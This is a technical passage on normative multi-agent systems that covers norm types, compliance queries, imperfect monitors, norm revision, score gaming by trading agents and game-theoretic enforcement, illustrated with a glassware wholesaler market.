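A market also needs to forbid some actions and permit others. Singh distinguishes five types of norm, each with a condition and a result. When a norm ends, the verdict depends only on whether the condition held and whether the result came about. A dash in the table means there is nothing to judge.

| Condition held | Result came about | Commitment | Authorisation | Prohibition | Sanction | Power |
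|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | – | – | – | – | – |
| no | yes | satisfied | violated | – | – | – |
| yes | no | violated | – | satisfied | – | violated |
| yes | yes | satisfied | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

An authorisation lets someone do something under a condition. If the owner of a scientific instrument authorises a colleague to use it between seven and nine in the evening, the colleague violates the authorisation by using it at ten, but not by leaving it unused. The column for sanctions contains no violations, so an organisation that does not punish an offender has not broken the norm that allowed it to do so.

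A power is the ability to change other people's norms by declaring the change. An administrator of the ocean research network can admit a new member by creating an account. The administrator must not do this without approval from the membership department, but an account created without approval still works, so creating one both uses the power successfully and violates a prohibition. A power counts as violated only if the attempt to use it fails, for instance if the administrator follows the right procedure and no account appears.

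Custard has no separate type for sanctions and treats authorisations differently. In its main example, a patient lets a health coach read the medical data that a company stores online. Chopra and Singh regard the company as owing the coach access, because the coach is entitled to it. They also assume that access controls work, so no authorisation is ever violated. Unlike the other scheme, Custard therefore cannot produce violations of authorisations, which would distort any comparison of compliance figures between systems that used different schemes.

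### From a log to a verdict

Custard works on an ordinary database. Each kind of event has a table, and each row records one event with its time and an identifier, such as an order number, that links it to related events. The designer describes a norm in a few lines, and a compiler turns the description into database queries, one for each stage of the norm. To find out whether a commitment is violated, someone runs a query that computes the answer from the events instead of looking up a stored one.

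*Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019), a set of lecture slides, contains a commitment much like the wholesaler's. The buyer has ten days to pay at least 90 per cent of the quoted price, and the merchant then has five days to ship. A buyer who pays less has not met the condition, so the merchant has no obligation to ship.

For the glasses, let time run in whole days and suppose that the wholesaler quotes for three orders on day 1. A quote stays open until the end of day 10. In an adapted form of Custard's notation, the norm is:

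- commitment: Delivery, from seller to buyer
- create: Quoted
- detach: Paid, before Quoted + 10
- discharge: Delivered, before Paid + 4

The last line has a 4 because Custard excludes the final moment of an interval. If a buyer pays on day 2, the glasses must arrive before day 6, so day 5 is the last on-time day. Writing "Paid + 3" would make delivery on the third day after payment a violation.

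The table gives the log for the three orders and the results of running the queries on three different days.

| Order | Paid | Delivered | Stage on day 4 | Stage on day 6 | Stage on day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 1 | day 3 | discharged | discharged | discharged |
| 2 | day 2 | day 7 | detached | violated | violated |
| 3 | never | never | created | created | expired |

The seller met the norm on order 1. On order 2 it violated the norm when day 5 ended, and the delivery on day 7 does not undo that. On order 3 it never owed anything.

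The entry for order 2 on day 4 is the hardest to get right. The log contains a payment and no delivery, so a simple search for "paid but not delivered" would report a violation. If the glasses then came on day 5, the search would have to retract the violation. Custard avoids this by dating the missing delivery to the moment the deadline passes. Chopra and Singh prove that once a query has reported an event or a violation, no later entry in the log reverses it. The proof requires the log to be complete up to the deadline, so it would not cover a courier who uploaded the scan for day 5 on day 8.

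An earlier system shows how easy this mistake is to make. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) extends AMELI, the platform whose governors block invalid messages, so that it can also detect violations by messages it has let through. The paper translates each norm into a pattern that marks a violation in the record. A prohibition's pattern matches if the forbidden message exists. The pattern for an obligation with a deadline *D* matches if no message of the required kind exists with a time before *D*. Permissions have no pattern, because nobody can violate one. Read literally, the obligation pattern already matches order 2 on day 4. It gives the right answer only if the monitor waits for the deadline before applying it.

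Chopra and Singh cite the length of the queries Custard generates as evidence that it is useful. The query for one simple authorisation fills several dozen lines and contains many layers of smaller queries, which a programmer would otherwise have to write by hand. This is a good reason to automate the job, but it does not help a designer judge whether the few lines from which Custard generates the query express the norm the system's members had in mind.

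Agents, as well as the operator, can run such queries. *The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, describes a design for the ocean research network in which each agent updates the state of every norm that concerns it whenever it sends or receives a message or observes something. The agent can then check whether its own principal and other people are complying. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2019) give a practical reason for this. A norm that nobody enforces directly has an effect only when agents know about it and act on it. For example, a hospital has to notice that a patient's request obliges it to delete some data, and patients have to be able to recognise and avoid hospitals that ignore such requests.

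### From verdicts to a score

By day 11, the seller has discharged one commitment and violated another. If *D* is the number discharged and *V* the number violated, then

violation rate = *V* / (*V* + *D*) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 50 per cent.

Dividing by all three orders would give 33 per cent. This would make the seller look better than it should, because it would count a buyer's failure to pay as a delivery on time. A seller could lower the figure further just by issuing more quotes that nobody takes up.

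Orders that are not yet due cause a similar problem. Suppose a fast-growing seller has failed on five of the ten paid orders that have fallen due, and another 90 paid orders are still within their deadlines. The seller has failed on half of the orders that can be judged so far, but on only 5 per cent of all its paid orders. The lower figure would rise as the deadlines passed, unless new orders came in fast enough to keep it down.

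Mixing different types of norm can make a score almost meaningless. In Singh's scheme, a prohibition is satisfied whenever its condition holds and the forbidden act does not occur. If the market forbids sellers to bid in auctions, a seller who stays out of 1,000 auctions satisfies the prohibition 1,000 times. If it also takes two orders and delivers both late, it still scores 1,000 out of 1,002, or 99.8 per cent.

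The weight of each order can change a score just as much. Imagine a seller who delivers 98 orders worth $10 each and fails to deliver two worth $1,000 each. By number of orders, its compliance is

98 / 100 = 98 per cent.

By value, it is

(98 × $10) / (98 × $10 + 2 × $1,000) = $980 / $2,980 ≈ 33 per cent.

Custard can count events or add up their values, so a market could compute both figures from the same log. This seller has delivered every $10 order and no $1,000 order, so a buyer considering a particular order would do better to check its record on orders of a similar size than to rely on either figure.

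A running total may pass a threshold and then fall below it again if some of the amounts are negative. To keep its results stable, Custard dates a total to the end of the period it covers, which delays any norm that depends on that total. In Singh's health-data example, a third violation in the first month would not trigger the sanction until the year was over. The delay is unnecessary in this case, because a count of violations can never go down, but Custard applies the same rule to all totals.

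### Duties that begin with a violation

A seller's duty to refund a late order is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only to someone who has already violated another duty. Such obligations cause problems for any theory that treats norms as constraints.

The trouble is easiest to see in temporal logic, which many researchers use to write norms. It describes runs, the possible histories of a system, with symbols such as *G* for "always" and *F* for "now or at some later time". Let *L* mean that a delivery is late and *R* that the seller makes a refund. A designer who thinks of the delivery norm as a constraint might write it as

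*G* ¬*L*,

meaning that no delivery is ever late. The duty to refund would apply when this norm is in force and a delivery is late anyway:

(*G* ¬*L* and *L*) → *F* *R*.

But the part in brackets contradicts itself, because it requires a late delivery in a history where no delivery is ever late. The condition is therefore never true, and the duty never arises. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) uses a formula of this form to show the problem. People and programs can break norms without the system failing, so a violation is not a contradiction. Norms classify conduct as legal or illegal, whereas a constraint removes the illegal conduct from the description. The social laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz also leave out illegal conduct.

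Governatori goes further and doubts whether temporal logic is suitable for norms. The argument rests on an imaginary privacy act that forbids collecting personal data without a court order, but excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the data before looking at it. The act also forbids collecting medical data unless the collector is permitted to collect personal data. An organisation without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal data. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all of them thought that collecting the medical data was illegal. Destroying the personal data excused the first offence but did not mean that the organisation had been permitted to collect it.

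Under Governatori's translation of the act into temporal logic, the whole sequence of events nevertheless counts as compliant. The translation expresses "the organisation may collect personal data" as "the organisation will at some time collect personal data". Once the organisation has collected the data, the formulas no longer rule out collecting medical data as well.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this is a fault in the translation and not in the logic. Being allowed to do something is different from doing it, and an obligation is different from a statement that something is always true. They use temporal logic to describe the runs that break the norms, instead of requiring every run to obey them. Adapted to the glasses, their formulas sort all possible histories into three classes:

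- fully compliant: *G* ¬*L* (no delivery is ever late)
- weakly compliant: *F* *L* and *G*(*L* → *F* *R*) (some delivery is late, and a refund follows every late delivery)
- violating: *F*(*L* and ¬*F* *R*) (some delivery is late and no refund follows)

Governatori had foreseen a reply of this kind and objected that if people first decide which histories are illegal and then write formulas to match, they have done the legal reasoning themselves. This objection has some force against a logic that is supposed to draw conclusions from the text of a statute. It matters less for a market's monitor, because somebody has to decide exactly what the delivery norm means before any software can apply it, whether the norm is written in Custard or in temporal logic. Both sides also agree that a designer cannot represent a norm as a formula that is true of everything that happens, which is the most important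 point here.

The formulas for the glasses have a different weakness. If the seller delivers two orders late and then refunds only one buyer, the history still counts as weakly compliant, because the refund comes after both late deliveries. Recurring duties are a known difficulty in this field. According to *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), one earlier formal model could not represent repeated obligations such as paying rent, and in another a norm could not become active again after a violation. Custard treats every order as a separate commitment with its own identifier, so a refund for one order cannot make up for the late delivery of another.

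A violation can create duties for enforcers too. In an example from Aldewereld and colleagues, an enforcing agent has to deduct 50 credits from anyone who breaks a ban on smoking.

*Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) adds two stages to the life of a violated commitment. The commitment becomes "extinguished" if the debtor carries out the remedy in time, and "irrecoverable" if not. In the paper's example, an auctioneer must lower the price within a few seconds when nobody has bid, and can extinguish a violation by paying a fine. The auction's software may also announce the lower price itself and reduce the auctioneer's public reputation. Whether it does so does not affect the commitment's stage, because the auctioneer is not responsible for what the software does.

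If the seller refunds order 2, Fornara and Colombetti's record will list the delivery commitment as extinguished. Custard will still list the delivery commitment as violated, and will list a second commitment, to refund, as discharged. Both records contain the facts, but either can be miscounted. Counting only commitments whose current stage is "violated" would miss order 2 in the first record once the refund arrived. Counting all commitments in the second record would include the refund as a success and cut the violation rate from one in two to one in three. To find out how often glasses arrive on time, the market has to count refunded orders but not the refunds themselves.

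## Formal limits: when a judgement under a norm is wrong

Software that compares a log with a norm can apply every definition correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. The log may be false, for example if a courier scans a crate as delivered while it is still in the van. Even if the log is accurate, the norm may be badly chosen. A crate of chipped glasses that arrives on Wednesday is a bad delivery, but it satisfies the delivery norm.

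### What a monitor has to observe

To judge the wholesaler, a monitor has to find out whether the restaurant paid, whether the glasses arrived, and whether the deadline had passed. It also has to identify whose conduct it is judging. Noriega and colleagues point out that without reliable identities, nobody has a legitimate basis for deciding who obeyed a rule. An operator can easily give every participant an account, but tying each account to a person or company in the physical world is harder.

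Unmet obligations are usually easier to detect than breaches of prohibitions. A wholesaler that has delivered gains by proving it, so it will send the signed receipt without being asked, and the market can treat a missing receipt as a violation. (Agents may also send false receipts, which is a separate problem.) Nobody has a similar motive to report a breach of the ban on sellers bidding in auctions. Noriega and colleagues note that detecting such a breach requires pervasive monitoring. The market would have to watch every auction and check whether any bidder was a seller with a second account. It cannot ask sellers to prove their compliance instead, since no receipt shows that a seller never bid. An agent with no recorded breaches of a prohibition may therefore have breached it undetected.

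Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues sort checks by how hard they are to carry out. Software can look up a user's access rights at any time. Checking whether a buyer made at least one bid before leaving an auction house is slow if the software has to search all the logs, but quick if the platform keeps a list of each buyer's bids. People with other sources of information have to check whether the data in a police register are correct. If two auctioneers exchange messages outside the system, the operator can at best look for something observable that tends to accompany such messages. This proxy makes the norm checkable, but it can be present without the forbidden act, and the act can happen without it.

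### Which violations a monitor can detect

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) defines a monitor as a function that assigns to each history *r* of the system a set *m*(*r*) of histories that might have happened, given the monitor's evidence. The monitor detects a violation if every history in *m*(*r*) violates the norm, and compliance if every one complies. If the set contains some of each, the monitor reaches no verdict. An ideal monitor always identifies the true history, so *m*(*r*) = {*r*}.

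Suppose the market's bank records only whether the restaurant paid, and the courier records only whether the glasses arrived in time. Four histories are possible, and the only violation is the one in which the restaurant paid but the glasses did not arrive in time.

| What happened | Bank's record alone | Courier's record alone | Both records |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid, delivered | no verdict | no violation | no violation |
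| paid, not delivered | no verdict | no verdict | violation |
| not paid, delivered | no violation | no violation | no violation |
| not paid, not delivered | no violation | no verdict | no violation |

When the restaurant has paid and the glasses have not come, the bank's record is compatible with a delivery on time, and the courier's record is compatible with an order that nobody paid for. Combining the two monitors means keeping only the histories that both allow:

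*m*(*r*) = *m*₁(*r*) ∩ *m*₂(*r*).

Bulling and colleagues give an example in which two cars approach a bottleneck from opposite ends. Three simple monitors each miss some violations of the priority rule, but together they detect every violation.

A monitor in this framework never reports a violation that did not happen, provided that it never rules out the true history. It reports a violation only when every history it has not ruled out is a violation, and the true history is one of these.

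Detecting every violation is more demanding. Bulling and colleagues study monitors built from yes-or-no observations, each expressed in temporal logic. A monitor with *n* observations can sort histories into at most 2ⁿ groups, and it cannot distinguish histories within a group. They prove that a monitor detects every violation, and nothing else, exactly when no group contains both a violating history and a compliant one. The bank's record fails this test because it puts the first two rows of the table in the same group, but adding the courier's record separates them.

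The theorem gives designers a condition to check, but checking it can be slow. Deciding whether a given set of observations is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of finding a useful social law. The guarantee against false accusations also depends on the proviso that the monitor never excludes the true history. Bulling and colleagues mention a noisy camera that registers an event that never happened. A monitor with such a camera may exclude the true history, and then it can accuse an innocent agent.

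### Replacing the norm with one the monitor can check

If better observation is impossible or too expensive, the designer can keep the monitor and change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to do this while missing as few violations as possible. It starts from an "ideal" norm, with a condition *c*, a required or prohibited state *φ* and a deadline *d*, and a fixed list of yes-or-no questions that the monitor can answer. An approximation is a norm that uses only those questions, and anything that violates it must also violate the ideal norm. With the optimal approximation, the monitor detects every violation that it would detect with any other approximation.

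Their construction replaces each part of the norm with an observable condition. For any condition *x*, let *x*⁻ be the broadest observable condition that guarantees *x*, and *x*⁺ the narrowest observable condition that *x* guarantees. Alechina and colleagues prove that the optimal approximations are

obligation (*c*, *φ*, *d*) → (*c*⁻, *φ*⁺, *d*⁻)

prohibition (*c*, *φ*, *d*) → (*c*⁻, *φ*⁻, *d*⁺).

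In both cases, the new norm applies only when the old one certainly does. An agent violates the new obligation only if it has certainly failed to do what the old one required by the time the old deadline has certainly passed. It violates the new prohibition only if it has certainly done the forbidden thing before the old deadline.

In the paper's running example, a road has a limit of 60 mph and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The optimal approximation is therefore a ban on driving faster than 70, which catches drivers at 80, misses drivers at 70, and never fines anyone who obeys the real limit. The delivery norm has a similar problem if the courier's scans record the day of arrival but not the hour. The market cannot check whether a crate arrived by noon on Thursday, so the deadline it can enforce without risking an unjust penalty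 is the end of Thursday, and a crate that arrives late, at four that afternoon, still passes.

This method misses some violators by design, to avoid accusing the innocent. A market that gave priority to catching every late seller could instead enforce a deadline of the end of Wednesday, but it would then accuse sellers who delivered on Thursday morning. The procedure also takes exponential time in the worst case, and Alechina and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as one that probably has no fast general solution. For a norm with only a few observable conditions, as in these examples, a person can find the answer by hand.

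### When violators are rare

Many real monitors can be mistaken in both directions, and a small rate of error does more damage than it might seem. Suppose that 1,000 agents trade in the market and 20 of them are violators. A monitor catches 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags

0.95 × 20 = 19 guilty agents

0.05 × 980 = 49 innocent agents.

Only 19 of the 68 flagged agents, or 28 per cent, are guilty. In general, if *p* is the share of violators, *s* the share of violators that the monitor catches and *f* the share of innocent agents that it flags, then

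probability that a flagged agent is guilty = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The result depends heavily on *p*. With 200 violators, 83 per cent of the flagged agents would be guilty, but with two, only about 4 per cent would be. When a market reduces violations, its monitor's accusations therefore become less reliable, even though the monitor has not changed. With 20 violators, the market would have to cut the rate of false flags from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for 95 per cent of the accusations to be correct.

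A second check helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 68 flagged agents, it would on average flag 18 of the guilty and two or three of the innocent again, so about 88 per cent of those flagged twice would be guilty. But if both monitors relied on the same courier's scans, a bad scan would cause both to err.

Totals are easier to correct than individual verdicts. The monitor reports that 6.8 per cent of agents are violators, when the true figure is 2 per cent. An operator who knows the error rates can recover the truth:

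(0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02.

From that, the operator learns how common violations are, but not which of the 68 agents committed them. The same errors make individual sellers' scores less reliable. If the error rates apply to each order, a seller who delivers all 200 orders on time can expect about 10 false flags, and one who delivers four late can expect about 14 flags in total. Chance moves such counts up or down by about three, so a buyer could easily rank these sellers in the wrong order. Both kinds of error also weaken deterrence, because they reduce what an agent gains by complying.

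These figures are illustrative, and an operator has to measure the real error rates of each monitor, including any language model used as one. A monitor that can return "no verdict", as in the framework of Bulling and colleagues, has an advantage over one that must always choose between guilty and innocent, because the operator can send doubtful cases for closer review.

### When the norm itself is inaccurate

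Even a perfect monitor will give bad verdicts if the norm does not serve its purpose. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, imagine a 10-kilometre road on which no car should spend more than 35 minutes. The speed limit is 15 km/h. At that speed the trip takes 40 minutes, so every driver who obeys the limit defeats the objective. Their suggestions include raising the limit, or cutting the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 so that more drivers break the limit. The lower fine might get traffic moving, but every trip that met the objective would still count as a violation. If the norm is used to judge conduct, only changing the norm solves the problem.

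Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a norm as a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into two classes. Their data are traces, records of what each agent did. The norm sorts the traces into compliant and violating. Separately, an evaluator labels each trace as good or bad for the system's objectives. The norm is right about a trace if it is good and compliant, or bad and violating, and

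accuracy = traces the norm gets right / all traces.

They tested the idea in a traffic simulator on a 10-kilometre stretch of highway. A typical norm forbids cars to exceed 70 km/h between the second and seventh kilometres. A journey was labelled good if the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second throughout and the trip took less than 450 seconds, which requires an average of more than 80 km/h. The revision program received only the labels, not the emissions or travel times. In each of 100 simulations, 1,500 cars and trucks drove under one randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of them always obeyed it, and the rest ignored it and drove as fast as they could.

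On average, the original norms judged 54 per cent of journeys correctly. Most of the errors were journeys that obeyed the norm but failed the objective, which made up 44 per cent of all journeys. Only 4 per cent broke the norm and failed, so the norms caught about one bad journey in twelve. About 94 per cent of journeys were compliant, which shows that a high rate of compliance can be a poor guide to whether the objective is met. These norms were chosen at random, so the figures do not show how well a competent designer would do.

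The program revises a norm by making parts of it more or less specific, using conditions that occur in the recorded traces. It can weaken the norm to forbid less, for example by raising the speed limit or applying it only to trucks. It can also strengthen the norm to forbid more, or alter it by doing both at once. It then picks the most accurate candidate. Weakening raised average accuracy only to 56 per cent, as expected given that most of the norms were already too lax. Strengthening raised it to 75 per cent and alteration to 78 per cent. Choosing at random among the altered candidates gave 51 per cent, which is worse than leaving the norms unchanged, so the improvement came from the selection.

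The program does not attempt the harder task of finding a perfect norm, one that agents obeyed in every good trace and violated in every bad one. According to Dell'Anna and colleagues in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021), even deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete.

The gains were smaller on new traffic. When the program learned from three quarters of the journeys in a simulation, the altered norms still judged 78 per cent of the remaining quarter correctly, but those vehicles had driven under the same original norm. On new traffic with no norm in force, accuracy rose only from 50 to 59 per cent. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2023), the same team's short version, presented at the IJCAI conference, reports average improvements of about 30 per cent on the recorded journeys and 13 per cent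 on unseen ones. The full paper's results for single norms are lower, at 24 and 9 percentage points.

Neither test put the revised norm into force to see how the vehicles would respond. Drivers change their behaviour when the rules change, so a norm that accurately describes past bad journeys may not prevent future ones.

### Meeting the letter and defeating the purpose

The simulated vehicles were not trying to exploit the norms. An agent that optimises its compliance score would look for conduct that is misjudged under the norm, if such conduct is cheaper. Suppose that 1,000 crates arrived on time last year and ten of them contained chipped glasses. Under a norm that covers only punctuality, 990 deliveries were judged correctly, an accuracy of 99 per cent. If chipped glasses cost the wholesaler one euro less per crate, an agent that maximises profit while keeping a perfect score will ship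 only chipped glasses. Every judgement under the norm will then be wrong, although neither the norm nor the monitor has changed. Accuracy on past conduct is thus a poor guide once agents start to optimise against the measure. The drop from 78 to 59 per cent on the highway is only indirect evidence for this, since it came from a change in traffic.

Approximated norms are especially easy to exploit, because there is a known gap between what the norm requires and what is checked. Alechina and colleagues describe a university that requires lecturers to send students proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the work. Proper feedback would pass this test, but so would a paragraph copied to every student. Alechina and colleagues also argue that agents need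 to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. Telling agents this is fair to them, but it also shows them what they can get away with. For example, drivers who learn that a speed camera reacts only above 70 mph have little reason to slow down to a 60 mph limit.

Scoring an agent can reward bad behaviour even when each verdict is right. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has one free van and two crates, one a day overdue and the other due this afternoon. If it maximises the share of orders delivered on time, it will send the second crate, since delivering the first can no longer change its score. If new orders keep coming in, the overdue crate may never leave the warehouse. The agent could also raise its score by refusing orders from distant restaurants, since those orders are more likely to arrive late, but the market would then serve fewer people.

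### Revision, audits and outcomes

The market can revise the norm to require undamaged glasses and add a penalty for each further day of delay. Data-driven revision could help to find gaps in the norm, but only after they have caused enough harm to appear in the records, and only if somebody has labelled those records correctly. After a revision, the agents can adapt to the new norm. Frequent changes also make it hard to compare a seller's score this year with its score last year.

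Audits can catch conduct that is too expensive to check every time. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend random verification for such cases, like the security checks on airline passengers. If the market opens a randomly chosen 5 per cent of crates, the probability of catching a seller who ships *k* bad ones is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which comes to 64 per cent for 20 crates and 95 per cent for 60. Random audits therefore work well against a persistent cheat but poorly against a single serious violation. They work best if the inspectors also vary what they look for, counting the glasses in one crate and examining them for chips in the next, so that an agent cannot prepare for one known test. They fail if the agent can tell which orders the inspectors will open. Audits also help with rare violators, because inspecting the 68 agents that a cheap monitor has flagged costs much less than inspecting all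 1,000.

A market that judges outcomes as well as acts does not have to foresee every trick. It can ask restaurants whether they had enough usable glasses, and a low figure will reveal a problem even if every seller has a perfect record. But an outcome rarely depends on one agent alone. Dell'Anna and colleagues observe that a norm cannot simply forbid collisions, since these also depend on other drivers and the weather. Their own labels have the same problem, because a driver stuck in a traffic jam caused by others can fail the time limit without doing anything wrong. Agents can also manipulate outcome measures, for example by serving only the customers who are easiest to please.

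Outcomes are therefore a better test of norms than of individual agents. The market can hold each seller to the delivery norm and use the restaurants' answers to decide whether that norm needs changing. Noriega and colleagues describe cases in which agents comply but the system would do better if they did not. They propose changing the norms rather than the treatment of agents who deviate.

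## Game theory: why self-interested agents care how they are judged

Deliveries can still be late in a market with a good norm and good monitoring, because a verdict alone has no effect on a seller. The wholesaler's agent has reason to care about the verdict only if other people act on it, for instance by charging a fine or buying their glasses elsewhere. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives conditions under which such responses are enough to make a self-interested agent comply.

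### What a violation has to cost

Suppose that delivering late gains the wholesaler *g* euros. The market sanctions late sellers with probability *p* and, by mistake, punctual sellers with probability *q*. A sanction costs the seller *s* euros, whether as a fine or as lost business. Measured against a punctual delivery that nobody punishes, the average results are

late delivery: *g* − *ps*

punctual delivery: −*qs*.

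Compliance pays when −*qs* is at least as large as *g* − *ps*, which means

*g* ≤ (*p* − *q*)*s*.

Suppose a seller gains 20 euros by delivering late, the market catches 40 per cent of late sellers, and a sanction costs 60 euros. If the market never punishes punctual sellers, delivering late raises the seller's expected sanction by 0.4 × 60 = 24 euros, so compliance pays. If the market wrongly punishes 15 per cent of punctual sellers, delivering late raises the expected sanction by only (0.4 − 0.15) × 60 = 15 euros, so the seller does better by delivering late. With these figures, compliance stops paying once the market punishes more than about 6.7 per cent of punctual sellers.

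The market could restore the incentive by raising the fine to 80 euros, since 0.25 × 80 = 20. But punctual sellers would then lose an average of 12 euros per order to undeserved fines, and those with thin margins might leave. If *p* and *q* are equal, no fine is large enough, because a seller's conduct doesn't affect its chance of being fined.

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same point in words when they say that norms stop motivating agents if the system sanctions agents without reason. They also warn against very high sanctions, which leave nothing to deter an agent that has already violated a norm. If the market expelled sellers for a single late crate, a seller that was an hour late would have no reason to deliver at all.

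### Changing the game

The condition takes *p*, *q* and *s* as given, but somebody has to set them. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat this as a problem of changing a game. They draw the game as a tree, in which each branch is a possible move and each end point has a payoff for every player. In their running example, the norm permits a robot arm to move a block only if nothing is on it. The arm gets 1 for breaking the norm by moving a whole stack, and 0 for a legal move.

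Regimentation removes illegal moves from the game tree. Enforcement leaves them available but changes the payoffs so that the legal move is worth more to the agent, which makes a violation irrational rather than impossible.

A person or program usually has to carry out the sanction, which adds a player to the game. After the agent moves, this enforcer decides whether to reward or punish it. The table shows the payoffs in one version of the example, with the agent's first and the enforcer's second.

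| | Enforcer rewards violators and punishes the compliant | Enforcer punishes violators and rewards the compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates the norm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent complies | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only one here is the bottom right cell, where both players do what the designer wants. But if the enforcer received 0 whatever it did, the top left cell, where the agent breaks the norm and the enforcer rewards it, would also be an equilibrium. The enforcer therefore needs supervision too, like the inspectors in the transplant example. Grossi and colleagues report a suggestion by Boella and van der Torre that enforcers could control one another, provided they do not collude.

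The framework also covers an arrangement between regimentation and enforcement, in which the system lets an action happen and undoes it if the result is bad. With a norm against throwing a six with a die, for example, regimentation would have to forbid all throws, whereas a system that can undo moves can allow every throw and cancel the sixes. The market could similarly hold the restaurant's payment until the glasses arrive, and return it if they do not.

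A designer can also change what counts as a violation without changing the enforcement. If the market's enforcers already fine every seller that violates the delivery norm, and the designer expands the definition of a violation to include delivering chipped glasses, sellers that deliver them will face the same fines.

### Whether to accept a norm at all

In an open system, each builder decides whether its agent will follow the norms. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) models this decision as a game. In its example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time, as two wholesalers might share a loading bay. The agent holding the resource can keep it or pass it on, and the proposed norm forbids keeping it.

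Each agent has a ranked list of goals, and its score is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Without the norm, both agents score 4, because it is always possible for each to get the resource back. If both comply, each scores 6, because it is certain to keep getting the resource back. If only one complies, it stays at 4, while the other scores 7 because it is certain to get the resource back and can then keep it for ever. The table shows how much each agent gains compared with having no norm.

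| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 does not | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm individually rational if every agent is better off when all comply than it would be without the norm. This norm is individually rational, because each agent gains 2. They call a norm a Nash implementation if no agent can gain by defecting while the others comply. This norm is not a Nash implementation, because a lone defector gets 3 instead of 2, so an agent that wants the norm to exist still has a reason to break it. The other three cells are all equilibria, so the agents can settle on any outcome except the one in which both comply.

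The scores are ranks, so subtracting a fine from them is not meaningful. If the scores were euros, each agent would do better to comply, whatever the other did, if the expected sanction (*p* − *q*)*s* were more than 1 euro.

A designer can quickly check whether a given norm is a Nash implementation by testing whether any agent would gain by abandoning it while the others comply. Finding out whether any such norm exists is NP-complete, like the search for a useful social law. The model also treats compliance as a single choice that the builder makes before the system runs. An agent that complies gives up the forbidden moves altogether, so the model cannot represent an agent that usually delivers on time but is late once for a good reason.

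### Punishment without an authority

Some communities have no operator that can fine anyone. In a small group whose members can observe one another, the threat of exclusion may be enough. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, mention the medieval Maghribi traders, who relied on agents overseas. In a large group, a trader may know nothing about the next person it meets.

*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out step by step an extreme case that the economist Michihiro Kandori studied in 1992. In every round, the agents are paired at random, and each cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + *g* and the cooperator loses *l*. Agents see only what happens in their own encounters and cannot recognise anyone they have met before.

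Kandori's solution is a "contagion" strategy, in which an agent cooperates until it sees a defection and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection leaves two agents defecting, and they can turn two more in the next round. In a group of 100, defection can spread to everyone within six further rounds. Other agents eventually defect against the one that started it, so if agents care enough about the future, nobody gains by defecting first.

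The threat is hard to make credible. An agent that has just met a defector knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating, and that its own defections would speed up the collapse, so it may prefer to keep cooperating. Kandori's theorem avoids this by requiring *l* to be large enough that the risk of cooperating with a defector outweighs the benefit of slowing the contagion. As the group grows, the required loss becomes implausibly large. A single mistake also ends cooperation for good. The punishment then falls on agents that did nothing wrong, so *q* in the deterrence condition rises to the level of *p*.

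Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that a milder punishment works better. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, all the agents forget the past and cooperate again. The chance of an amnesty makes agents more willing to punish, because a defection now does less lasting harm. Ellison proved that sufficiently patient agents can then sustain cooperation for any values of *g* and *l*, and that small, independent mistakes do not destroy it. He also found a way to do without the random number. But an amnesty does not change an agent that always defects, and Pei notes that the others may see little point in cooperating again if they believe there are many such agents. Later work proved that in large anonymous groups, even a small chance that each player always defects can rule out cooperation.

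Trade raises a further difficulty, because refusing to buy can hurt the buyer. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from dealing with a seller that makes an effort and loses 1 if the seller does not. A restaurant that has received chipped glasses could spread the contagion by refusing to buy from the next seller it meets. But that seller is probably honest, so the restaurant would forgo a gain of 1. Pei describes a solution that Deb and González-Díaz published in 2019. All sellers provide good service for a long time, then poor service for a shorter time, and then good service permanently. Buyers cheated in the first period keep buying until the second, when they lose nothing by refusing. This proves that cooperation is possible, but it is hard to imagine anyone running a market with a scheduled period of poor service.

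These complicated strategies are necessary because nobody knows who did what. Kandori also considered communities in which every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with its conduct according to a fixed rule. Such a community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members. The restaurant can then refuse the seller that cheated and keep buying from the others.

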